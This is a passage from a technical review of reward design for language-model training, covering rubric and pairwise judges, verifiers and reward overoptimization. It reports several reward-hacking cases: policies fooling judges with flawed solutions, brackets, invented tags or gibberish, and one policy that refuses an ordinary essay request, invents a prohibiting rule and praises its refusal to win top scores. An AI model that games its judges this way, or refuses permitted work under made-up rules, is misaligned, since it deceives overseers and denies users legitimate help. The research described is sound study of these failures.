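*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) did have people evaluate its rubric-trained model, a small model meant to write long stories. The team bought 100 short-story anthologies, took 1,388 stories of up to 4,000 words from them, and had a language model write a prompt that could have produced each one. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on these prompts with GRPO. One training run took about 48 hours on four A100 processors and cost just under $500, including about $60 for the judge.

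The judge was Gemini 3 Flash. It followed a rubric with up to 100 points for six broad strengths, such as character depth, narrative arc and a distinctive voice, and up to 151 points in deductions for ten kinds of fault, including generic language, predictable plots and explaining too much. It could also add up to 8 points for strengths not on the list and subtract up to 8 for unlisted faults. The training reward combined this score with rule-based penalties for repetition, wrong length and empty output.

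Rajendhran and colleagues measured the result with several other evaluators. One was GPT-5.4, from a different developer than the training judge, which used the training rubric to score stories for 180 new prompts. The original model averaged 18.5 and the trained one 52.1, while the human stories the prompts were based on averaged 68.7. On a separate rubric for long fiction, GPT-5.4 scored the original model 42.6 and the trained one 59.8, so the improvement was not limited to the criteria used in training. GPT-5.4 also gave its own stories 72.4 on the training rubric, higher than the human ones. Its scores may be biased toward its own style, or the rubric may reward qualities that strong models supply more reliably than published authors do.

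Two annotators then rated 60 texts without knowing which model had written them. The trained model won 67.5% of comparisons with the original, counting a tie as half a win (95% confidence interval 55% to 80%). It was about even with Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times as large, winning 51.2% of comparisons (41% to 61%).

Gemini 3 Flash, the training judge, rated the trained model more favorably than people did. In pairwise comparisons on 45 of the new prompts, it gave the trained model an Elo rating of 1419, against 1285 for Qwen3.5-27B and 1086 for the original. On the usual Elo scale, those gaps correspond to winning about 68% and 87% of comparisons, compared with 51% and 67.5% when people judged. The prompts were different, and the two annotators agreed only modestly (kappa 0.36), which tends to pull win rates toward 50%. Still, the difference is in the direction one would expect if the policy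 had partly learned its judge's preferences. Rajendhran and colleagues argue that self-preference cannot explain the ratings, because Gemini 3 Flash ranked its own stories below the trained model's. But a judge that doesn't favor its own writing can still overrate a policy that was trained for 160 steps on its judgments.

The annotators also described faults that the scores don't show. They praised the trained model's voice and its attention to the prompt but complained of heavy, jargon-filled prose and details that contradicted each other. The rubric already had a penalty for overwrought language, which the team had added after earlier models drifted toward purple prose.

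*POLARIS* is good evidence that training with a rubric can improve stories in ways people notice. It cannot show that the rubric works better than a reward model or a single overall score, because the team trained no policy on either. The team also ran each training method only once, so differences of a few points between methods could come from the random seed.

### The cost of comparing answers in pairs

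Pairwise judging can be more accurate, as the RewardBench 2 scores above suggest, but it usually takes more calls to the judge. For a group of eight answers, the main options are:

| Method | Calls, one order | Calls, both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Score each answer alone | 8 | Not applicable |
| Compare every pair | 28 | 56 |
| Compare seven answers with one reference from the group | 7 | 14 |
| Split the group into four random pairs | 4 | 8 |

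Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, compared how much judging time and how many evaluations pairwise and pointwise judges need. One pairwise judge matched each of eight answers with four others, which took 32 comparisons per prompt, while a pointwise judge needed 8 evaluations. Replacing another pairwise judge with their pointwise one cut judging time from 560 to 210 seconds per training step. Their judge took 22 hours longer to train but shortened reinforcement learning by 61 hours, a net saving of 39 hours.

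Their judge also shows that a pointwise scorer can be trained on preference pairs, without pointwise labels. During training, it writes several critiques and scores for each answer in a pair. A score for the preferred answer earns a reward if it exceeds the rejected answer's average score, and a score for the rejected answer earns one if it falls below the preferred answer's average. Trained on the same data, it averaged 77.1% on two benchmarks, compared with 77.7% for a pairwise judge and 71.6% for a Bradley-Terry reward model.

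A pointwise judge produces more ties than a pairwise judge. Song and colleagues found equal scores in 8.2% of benchmark pairs. Averaging eight scores per answer cut that to 0.47% but required eight times as many calls, cancelling the saving in calls. They tested the trained policies on knowledge and reasoning questions, so their work supports the compute figures but doesn't show which format trains a model to write better.

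Li and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both compared every answer with one randomly chosen reference, which keeps the pairwise format but takes roughly as much computation as pointwise scoring. The reward then depends on which answer is chosen. If the reference is the best of the eight answers, a perfectly consistent judge gives the other seven −1, and if it is the worst, they all get +1. One of these happens in a quarter of groups, and the verdicts then don't show how the seven differ. The graded verdicts in *Open Rubric System* reduce the problem, because a narrow loss and a heavy one earn different rewards. Song and colleagues note that earlier work on this shortcut did not measure how much it reduces performance.

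Random pairing has a similar weakness, since a very good answer gets a negative reward if its partner is better still. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used random pairing to train three small Qwen models to play characters in conversation. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and an answer won only if it won both times. When the verdicts conflicted, the team dropped both answers from the update. With a judge as sensitive to order as DeepSeek-V3.2, this rule would discard about a third of the close comparisons. To discourage padding, the team also gave longer winners a smaller reward than the shortest winner in the group.

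On the 3-billion-parameter model, this pairwise reward did slightly better than ordinary GRPO with scalar scores. It scored 4.97 instead of 4.88 for staying in the character's style, and 4.90 instead of 4.79 for knowledge of the character. The length adjustment and the dropped ties changed at the same time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pairwise format. The scores also came from automatic evaluation, and Cao and colleagues leave human assessment to future work. In *Open Rubric System*, pairwise training scored 1.9 points higher than pointwise training on average, but slightly lower on EQ-Bench. The evidence for pairwise rewards in subjective training is therefore more accurate judging and small gains that people have not yet confirmed.

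### Loss of variety

Training on preferences tends to narrow what a model writes, as expected given raters' taste for familiar text. Cao and colleagues measured this by sampling several responses to the same prompt, converting each into a vector that represents its meaning, and counting the clusters the vectors formed. If a model always made the same point in different words, its responses would form one cluster.

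| Training | 3B model | 1.5B model | 0.6B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.28 | 4.08 | 3.53 |
| PPO | 1.54 | 1.97 | 1.60 |
| GRPO | 1.98 | 2.39 | 1.39 |
| Pairwise reward with variety reward | 2.27 | 3.02 | 2.04 |

PPO cut the number of clusters by more than half in all three models, and GRPO cut it by 40% to 61%. Measures of variety in wording can miss much of this loss. In the 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO cut the number of clusters by 40% but lowered the share of distinct two-word sequences only from 0.67 to 0.64, so the wording still varied while the responses differed less in meaning. Some narrowing is desirable in role-play because an untrained model's variety includes out-of-character responses, but cluster counts don't show whether training removed those responses or good ones.

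The pairwise format alone did not preserve variety. Without a separate reward for variety, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with the pairwise method produced 1.84 clusters, slightly fewer than with GRPO. Cao and colleagues added a bonus based on each response's distance from the average meaning of its subgroup, ranging from 0 for the closest response to 1 for the most distant. The bonus raised the number of clusters to 2.27 and left the character scores almost unchanged, but the score for general answer quality fell from 2.81 to 2.60. Across the three models, the full method produced about 29% more clusters than GRPO on average, though still far fewer than the models produced before training.

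Distance between responses is easy to reward but is not necessarily related to quality. When the team kept the variety bonus but replaced the pairwise comparisons with scalar scores, the number of clusters rose to 7.67, more than twice that of the untrained model, but the style score fell to 4.22, not far above the untrained model's 4.04. Variety was easier for the policy to increase than quality. The bonus also switches off when all the responses in a subgroup are very similar, which keeps the policy from pursuing trivial differences. This removes the bonus for the prompts where the collapse is worst, so the bonus is better suited to slowing the loss of variety than to reversing it.

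Similar answers also give GRPO less to learn from. Rajendhran and colleagues expected stories to earn increasingly similar scores during training, so they added the human-written story to each group of five model-written ones. The human story does not affect the group's average or standard deviation, but GRPO trains the policy on it as if the policy had written it, with the human story's advantage multiplied by at most 0.4. If the five model stories earn 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, their average is 0.50 and their standard deviation is about 0.07. A human story that earns 0.70 is 2.8 standard deviations above the average, so its advantage is at most about 1.1, compared with about 1.4 for the best model story.

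Adding the human stories raised GPT-5.4's average rubric score from 49.7 to 52.1. For requests of 8,000 to 12,000 words, far longer than any story in training, the score rose from 37.7 to 44.1. Training the model to imitate the same human stories without any reward lowered the score from the original model's 18.5 to −60.6, and the model wrote far more than the prompts asked for.

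## Training experiments comparing judged rewards with direct reward functions

Training experiments on writing compare one kind of judgment with another because a piece of writing, such as a condolence note, has no answer key. Math problems do, so a researcher can train one copy of a model on the verdicts of an AI judge that hasn't seen the key, train another on the key itself, and measure both against the key. Any difference in accuracy beyond chance must come from the reward.

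### A judge that does not see the answer

Wang (2026) ran this comparison in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* using GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate 2,000 worked solutions, then trained with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. The judge received the problem and a proposed solution and answered whether the final answer was correct. The reward ranged from 0 to 1 and was calculated from how strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No".

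Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, using eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows seven of these combinations and the two runs that used the answer key. Accuracy is measured on 200 problems that the policy had not trained on.

| Policy | Source of reward | Accuracy, start | Accuracy, step 150 | Answers the judge accepts, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
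| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 33% | 2% | 62% to 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% | 9% | 68% to 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 33% | 25% | 57% to 91% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 33% | 33% | 47% to 58% |
| 0.5B | Answer key | 33% | 32% | Not applicable |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 43% | 78% to 99% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 61% | 59% | 69% to 90% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 61% | 66% to 78% |
| 1.5B | Answer key | 61% | 65% | Not applicable |

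Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. Accuracy rose by an average of at most 3.7 points in any combination, even at its peak during training. Chance alone could produce a change of that size on 200 problems.

The policies fooled the judges with fluent solutions that contained a mistake, not with strange symbols. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer with a reward of 0.82.

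To test whether the training recipe was the problem, Wang re-evaluated the policies trained on the answer key, using 500 problems. The 1.5B policy had gained 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6). The 0.5B policy had gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), not a detectable improvement. The smaller policy's failure to improve therefore cannot be attributed to the judges, since the answer key did not clearly improve it either. But training with five of the seven judges lowered its accuracy to 25% or less, while training on the answer key left it almost unchanged. The 1.5B policy gained more from the answer key than from the judges, though the low end of the confidence interval for that gain is below the best gain under a judge.

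A developer watching the training logs could have missed the problem, because the policy's answers during training became more accurate at first in 11 of the 12 combinations. With the 0.5B policy, the share of correct answers rose from about 22% to between 29% and 47%. Wang examined four of these cases and found that the policy had mostly become more consistent. Its random samples now resembled its most likely answer, but that answer was not detectably more accurate. The same thing happened early in training when the answer key supplied the reward, so this pattern alone is not evidence that the policy is exploiting a judge.

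The policies fooled better judges less. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start, then tracked the share of wrong answers it accepted. With the 0.5B policy, that share rose from 16% to 47% for the 7B Qwen judge, which is 37% of the largest possible rise, and from 45% to 99% for the 1.5B judge. Across the 12 combinations, the rise as a percentage of the largest possible rise had a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14) with the judge's initial ability to score correct answers above wrong ones.

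Size alone did not make a judge reliable. In late training, an 8B Llama judge accepted 76% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers, and a 7B OLMo-2 judge accepted 89%. The gap in ability between judge and policy also did not explain how quickly the policy exploited the judge. The 0.5B policy exploited the 3B judge 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5B policy exploited the 7B judge, even though the 3B judge had the larger lead over its policy. Twelve combinations are too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap.

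The models were small, and each combination had only two to four runs. All runs used the same task, prompt and training recipe, and the judges had to answer in one word without reasoning first. Wang discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, computed the statistics and drafted the manuscript under his direction, and that he checked the results. The experiment shows that a judge's approval can rise while accuracy stays flat or falls, but not how often this happens with larger models, a KL penalty or a judge that reasons.

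### A judge that does see the answer

Giving the judge the answer key makes its task easier, because it only has to compare two answers. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested such a judge on the same collection of problems. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, read the problem, the correct answer, and the policy's reasoning and answer, then scored correctness from 1 to 5. For comparison, a program checked the answer against the key and rewarded the required format.

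The team trained policies without any restraint, with a KL penalty, and with gradient regularization, which penalizes the policy when a small change in its parameters would change the reward sharply. The idea is that a trick for raising the reward often works only in a narrow form. For example, one arrangement of brackets may make the judge misscore an answer, while a slightly different one does not. If similar answers have similar true quality, then very different scores for two similar answers mean the reward is wrong for at least one of them. Keeping the policy where scores change slowly avoids such errors.

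| Accuracy on test problems | Program, 0.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No restraint | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Policies trained with the program did better in every comparison. Even with the best restraint, the judge-trained policies were 15 and 8 points behind. Without restraint, the 1.5B policy trained on the judge's scores ended with almost no correct answers. Ackermann and colleagues saw policies add many brackets and invented HTML tags to raise their scores. Showing the judge the answer key therefore did not prevent exploitation, although a judge this small may be easy to confuse.

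The restraint made a difference of 66 points for the 1.5B policy under the judge, but only about 3 points under the program. It also adds fairly little training time. In one of the team's experiments, it raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

Gradient regularization also helped in training with a reward model on general instructions. A 3-billion-parameter policy won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers when trained with gradient regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty, and 44.2% with neither. GPT-4.1 Nano both judged these comparisons and supplied the preferences used to train the reward model, so the test does not show that people would prefer the answers. The theory is also limited because it assumes a simplified policy and a meaningful distance between answers, and the method could lead a policy toward a region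 where the judge is consistently wrong.

### When the rule is too strict

Rule-based checkers can reject correct answers that are written differently from the reference. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a physics question where a checker rejected "4.9 N·m" because the reference answer was "4.9 J", although both express the same amount of work. They trained a small language model to decide whether an answer matches the reference. Among 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash considered correct, the rule-based checker accepted 22.2% and the trained verifier accepted 78.7%. The verifier was trained on Gemini's annotations, which gave it an advantage on this test.

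Ma and colleagues then trained the same 4-billion-parameter model for 120 steps with each checker. The model-based verifier produced slightly better results on all four sets of benchmarks, including 60.1% against 58.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 50.4% against 50.0% on mathematics. On GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the difference of 1.5 points is about three questions. These gains are much smaller than one would expect from the difference between 22% and 79%. A rule that rejects many correct answers still rewards some of them and hardly ever rewards a wrong one.

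Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often rule-based checkers wrongly accept or reject answers to mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers. They rejected more correct answers as the models became stronger and the answers more varied. The team then applied the rule first and used a language model to recheck only the answers that the rule had rejected. This raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% and increased training time by about a quarter.

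Huang and colleagues then trained the language model specifically to verify answers. On a fixed test, it found 62% of the correct answers that the rule had missed, up from 49%, with fewer false alarms. But after about 450 training steps, the policy began producing a single opening brace or a long stretch of gibberish, which the improved verifier accepted as correct. The reward rose sharply while real accuracy collapsed. The best accuracy before the collapse was 55.6%, hardly better than with the rule alone.

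Verifiers that write out their reasoning were especially vulnerable. In a separate test with deliberately bad answers, Ma and colleagues' verifier accepted gibberish 18% of the time. A verifier that gave its verdict directly almost never accepted the bad answers, and a policy trained against it did not learn to exploit it. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading answers more chances to influence the verdict. They recommend using a rule where it rarely accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones, and adding a model where the rule rejects too many correct answers.

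*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) also finds a tradeoff between strictness and flexibility. Specialized verifiers are highly accurate but miss some correct answers, while general language models accept more correct answers but are less reliable about which answers they accept. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses no verifier. Its reward depends on the probability that the policy gives to the reference answer, and its results match or exceed those of methods with a verifier. This approach still needs a reference answer, so it would be hard to apply to tasks with many good answers, such as writing a condolence note.

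The strongest case for judges comes from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), which studies problems whose answers are equations, matrices or other expressions that can be written in many equivalent forms. In 168 cases where a rule and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about an answer, o3 was right 94% of the time. The team also trained a reasoning judge on tasks with known answers, then used its comparisons of groups of the policy's answers as the reward. They report better results than with reward models or rules in mathematics and physics, and better results than with reward models on instructions that no program can check. The judge worked best when trained on answers from the policy it would later evaluate, and it then outperformed a larger judge that was only prompted.

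These results are compatible with Wang's. His experiment checked answers against correct labels, with a few errors in reading the final answer, and his judges were small and had no special training. Aggarwal and colleagues compared a strong, trained judge with a rule that often failed to recognize correct answers, so a better result for the judge doesn't show that it can replace correct labels.

### What a rule can score in writing

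A condolence note that reads only "Sorry, Maria" would pass a program's checks on length, name and bullet points. Such rules catch specific errors, but a policy trained on them alone gets no reward for writing well.

Even a correct rule can distort training when it is easier to satisfy than the real task. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the program rewarded both the right answer and the right format. Without regularization, the 0.5B policy optimized mainly for format, and its accuracy was 4 points lower than with gradient regularization. On a harder set of mathematics problems, a policy trained without regularization kept most of its progress on easy questions, but its accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000. With gradient regularization, it rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. The reward counted every correct answer equally, so the total could stay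 high while accuracy on difficult problems fell.

In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how to combine requirement checks with a judgment of quality. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on 200,000 human choices between pieces of writing. A second model listed the requirements in each prompt and checked whether the response met all of them. The second model was a prompted language model rather than a program, so the experiment compares two kinds of judgment, one about quality and one about mostly objective requirements.

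One example is a doctor's reply to a patient's thank-you letter, which had to begin and end with specified sentences. The policy trained only for writing quality produced a warm letter but left out the required opening. The policy trained on the average of both scores included the required sentences, but the text between them was formulaic.

Averaging can also reinforce a note that breaks the word limit. Suppose a policy writes four notes to Maria. One is within the limit and scores 6 out of 10 for quality. The other three are too long and score 2, 2 and 8. If the reward is the average of quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and a length score of 1 for notes within the limit and 0 for the rest, the rewards are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. GRPO then makes the long note with a quality score of 8 more likely, because its reward of 0.4 is above the group's average of 0.35.

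RLMR calculates a penalty for each group that is just large enough to prevent this:

penalty = (n · (highest score among violations + margin) − sum of all scores) / (n − k)

where n is the number of responses and k is the number that break a requirement. With a margin of 1, the penalty here is (4 · 9 − 18) / 1, or 18. The scores become 6, −16, −16 and −10, and their average is −9. Every note that breaks the limit is now at least one point below average, so GRPO makes all three less likely. If every response in a group breaks a requirement, the formula divides by zero. Liao and colleagues discard such groups, along with groups where all the scores are very high or very low.

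They compared the methods on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Reward | Writing quality, out of 10 | Wins against reference texts | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing reward model only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Requirement checks only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
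| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

ComplexBench and IFEval both test whether a model follows instructions. Claude models judged the first two measures. Training on either reward alone improved what that reward measured and worsened what the other measured. The model trained only on writing quality also wrote much longer responses, averaging more than 1,400 tokens by the end. The model trained only on requirement checks wrote worse than the original model.

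RLMR's advantage over simple averaging is less clear than it appears in the table. Without the step that discards uninformative groups, RLMR scored 7.34 for writing quality, only 0.21 above averaging. If the averaging method did not use that step, most of the remaining gain comes from selecting better training examples rather than from the penalty. The penalty seems to matter more for instruction following, because RLMR without the selection step scored 87.1% on IFEval.

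The human results are also weaker than the abstract of Liao and colleagues' 2026 version suggests. The abstract reports a 72.75% win rate in expert comparisons. In head-to-head comparisons on 200 prompts, however, RLMR won 45.5% against the policy trained on writing quality alone and 33.5% against the one trained on the average, and the rest were ties or losses. A simple win rate over 200 prompts would be a multiple of 0.5%, so the 72.75% probably combines several comparisons or gives some credit for ties. The evidence supports combining the two rewards, but it does not show that experts choose RLMR's writing nearly three times out of four.

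### How published recipes divide the work

Developers of large models also use both kinds of reward, often for different tasks. *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model, describes rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic. The developers avoided reward models for these tasks because they expected the policy to exploit such models during long training. For general requests, they used reward models for helpfulness and safety. They trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had labeled, and they varied the order of the answers and kept their lengths similar.

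In the revised version of the report, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek added details of how long it used each reward. The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400, explaining that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. This is a developer's account of what worked rather than a controlled comparison, but it fits the experiments with judges, where the damage grew as training continued.

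*Kimi K2*, a 2025 report from Moonshot AI, describes a different solution. The model trains with direct rewards on checkable tasks, and on open-ended tasks it also acts as its own judge, comparing pairs of its answers against written rubrics. The developers keep training the judge on tasks with verifiable results so that its standards improve along with the model's answers. Aggarwal and colleagues likewise train their judge on tasks with known answers before using it elsewhere. Both methods assume that a model that learns to recognize correct solutions also gets better at judging open-ended answers. This is uncertain for writing, since Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's reasoning ability and its agreement with people about creative texts.

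Some developers also treat the KL penalty differently depending on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues note that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, where it can slow learning, while others kept it for stability. Ackermann and colleagues' own results suggest that removing all such constraints is much riskier when a judge supplies the reward.

### From mathematics to style

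A judged reward may work better or worse for writing than for mathematics. A model with 0.5 billion parameters may be unable to solve a math problem however strongly the reward favors the right answer. But it may already be able to write a plainer or warmer sentence, so training only has to make such sentences more common. This may be why people noticed improvements in stories and greetings after training with a judge, while Wang found no gain in accuracy. His result therefore does not imply that judges cannot improve writing.

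Exploitation of a judge is harder to detect in writing than in math. If a judge accepts 31 as the sum of 5, 8 and 28, a researcher can catch the mistake with an answer key, but checking the judge's approval of an ornate metaphor means asking people, who may disagree. Judges are also less reliable on writing to begin with. Wang's best judge scored a correct solution above a wrong one about 88% of the time, while many judges agree with people on well under 70% of difficult writing pairs. The two figures are not directly comparable, because some of the shortfall on writing comes from disagreement among readers rather than judge error.

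Wang cites a creative writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, who tested the effect of judge quality directly by varying the sizes of the policy and the judge between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The judge's size made the most difference, even when the judge was already far larger than the policy. A conference rejected the paper, so the evidence is weak, but it agrees with Wang's finding that a better judge limits the damage.

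## What happens when training continues against a reward model or judge

Writing has no answer key to check a judge against during training, and paying people to rate every stage of a long run would cost too much. Researchers therefore often replace human raters with a strong model, the reference judge, and treat its preferences as the true ones. They train a weaker model, the training judge, on the reference judge's labels and use its scores as the reward. Both judges score the policy's answers as training proceeds. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the reference judge's scores fall, the policy is exploiting errors in the training judge.

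### The rise and fall of the reference score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the reference. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they held back a tenth for testing. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimized policies against these models with PPO or best-of-N sampling.

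The reference score rose at first and later fell, while the training reward model's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the change in the reference score, R:

best-of-N sampling: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α describes the initial gain per unit of distance, and β, a fitted constant unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty, describes how fast that gain erodes. The second formula peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The score returns to its starting level when d is e times as large, at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. If α is three times β, for example, the reference score peaks at a KL divergence of about 55 and returns to its starting level at about 403, beyond which the policy scores worse than it did before training.

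The team chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Random error alone does not explain the fall. Suppose each answer's training score is the sum of its true score and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers with high training scores then selects partly for noise, so the true score rises only half as fast as the training score, but it still rises. For the true score to fall, the errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

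Larger reward models had a smaller β in reinforcement learning, so their gains eroded more slowly, while α stayed nearly constant. More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons brought an improvement, but making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

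A larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy gained less from training because it started from a higher level. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might break down for policies capable of actively manipulating the reward model, which theirs were not.

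### The same pattern in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet its results follow a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, two related methods that apply different loss functions to the same preference pairs. They tried seven KL penalties for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

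Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. When the penalty for this movement was weak, most 6.9-billion-parameter policies performed best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, and IPO held up better than the other two methods. The formula Gao and colleagues developed for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, although a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, did about equally well.

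With DPO and SLiC, the policy's accuracy on preference pairs had little or no correlation with its win rate, so it was not a useful warning of the decline. Correcting for length changed the curve, but the decline remained, so the policies were not simply padding their summaries. The likely cause is the weakness in DPO's derivation described earlier, which lets probability move to answers that nobody has compared.

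### Judges with and without reasoning

Reasoning judges are often more accurate on fixed tests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, examines whether they are also more reliable in training. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of its judgments.

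The non-reasoning judges (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges (1.7 to 8 billion) first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its score. They then trained with GRPO on a reward that fell with the square of their error, so a judge wrong by 3 points earned 1 − 9/81, or 0.89. This second stage mainly taught them to finish their output in the right format.

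The team used these judges to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on about 117,000 general requests. Runs lasted up to 1,200 steps, or about 120 hours. A full-length run with a reasoning judge used 64 A100 GPUs, half of them to run the judge. Both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies on 1,000 requests held out from training.

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the reference judge fell. A larger training judge generally raised the peak reference score and delayed the decline, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it.

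Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed to do far better. Their scores from the reference judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then rapidly to a high level. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policies had learned to deceive the reference judge as well.

The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge learned to refuse the user's request, invent a rule that prohibited it, and add a passage praising the refusal as correct. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of this policy's answers and found the same strategy throughout. When a user asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the reference judge gave the policy's refusal a 9.

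After preliminary runs produced manipulative answers, the team told the judges to check for them and rate them very poorly. They later rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to target the invented rules, but the judge still failed to detect the trick.

The strategy also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On its 250 creative writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored 39.1% on a separate set of 500 harder prompts, mostly technical. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did not reach comparable scores. Liu and colleagues suspect this is due to differences between the starting models.

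### Similar agreement, different outcomes

Liu and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time to find out why the reasoning judges produced such high reference scores. The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference judge on 738 test answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
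|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned without the reference judge's | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the reference judge's | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8B, imitating brief reasoning | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| 8B, imitating medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better than with brief reasoning |
| 8B, imitating long reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
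| 4B, imitating long reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |

The agreement scores would not have predicted these results. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, yet the policy trained on it still collapsed. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than one point in agreement, but one led to falling reference scores and the other to very high ones.

Policies trained on judges that reasoned at greater length tended to get higher scores from the reference judge. Brief reasoning averaged 43 tokens, medium 200 and long 982. Policies trained on the judge with brief reasoning reached high training scores sooner and showed worse reward hacking. But reasoning was not enough in the two judges that learned it through reinforcement learning alone, without access to the reference judge's own reasoning. The judge's size also mattered. Policies trained on a 1.7-billion-parameter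 judge that imitated long reasoning still declined, though less than those trained on its non-reasoning counterpart.

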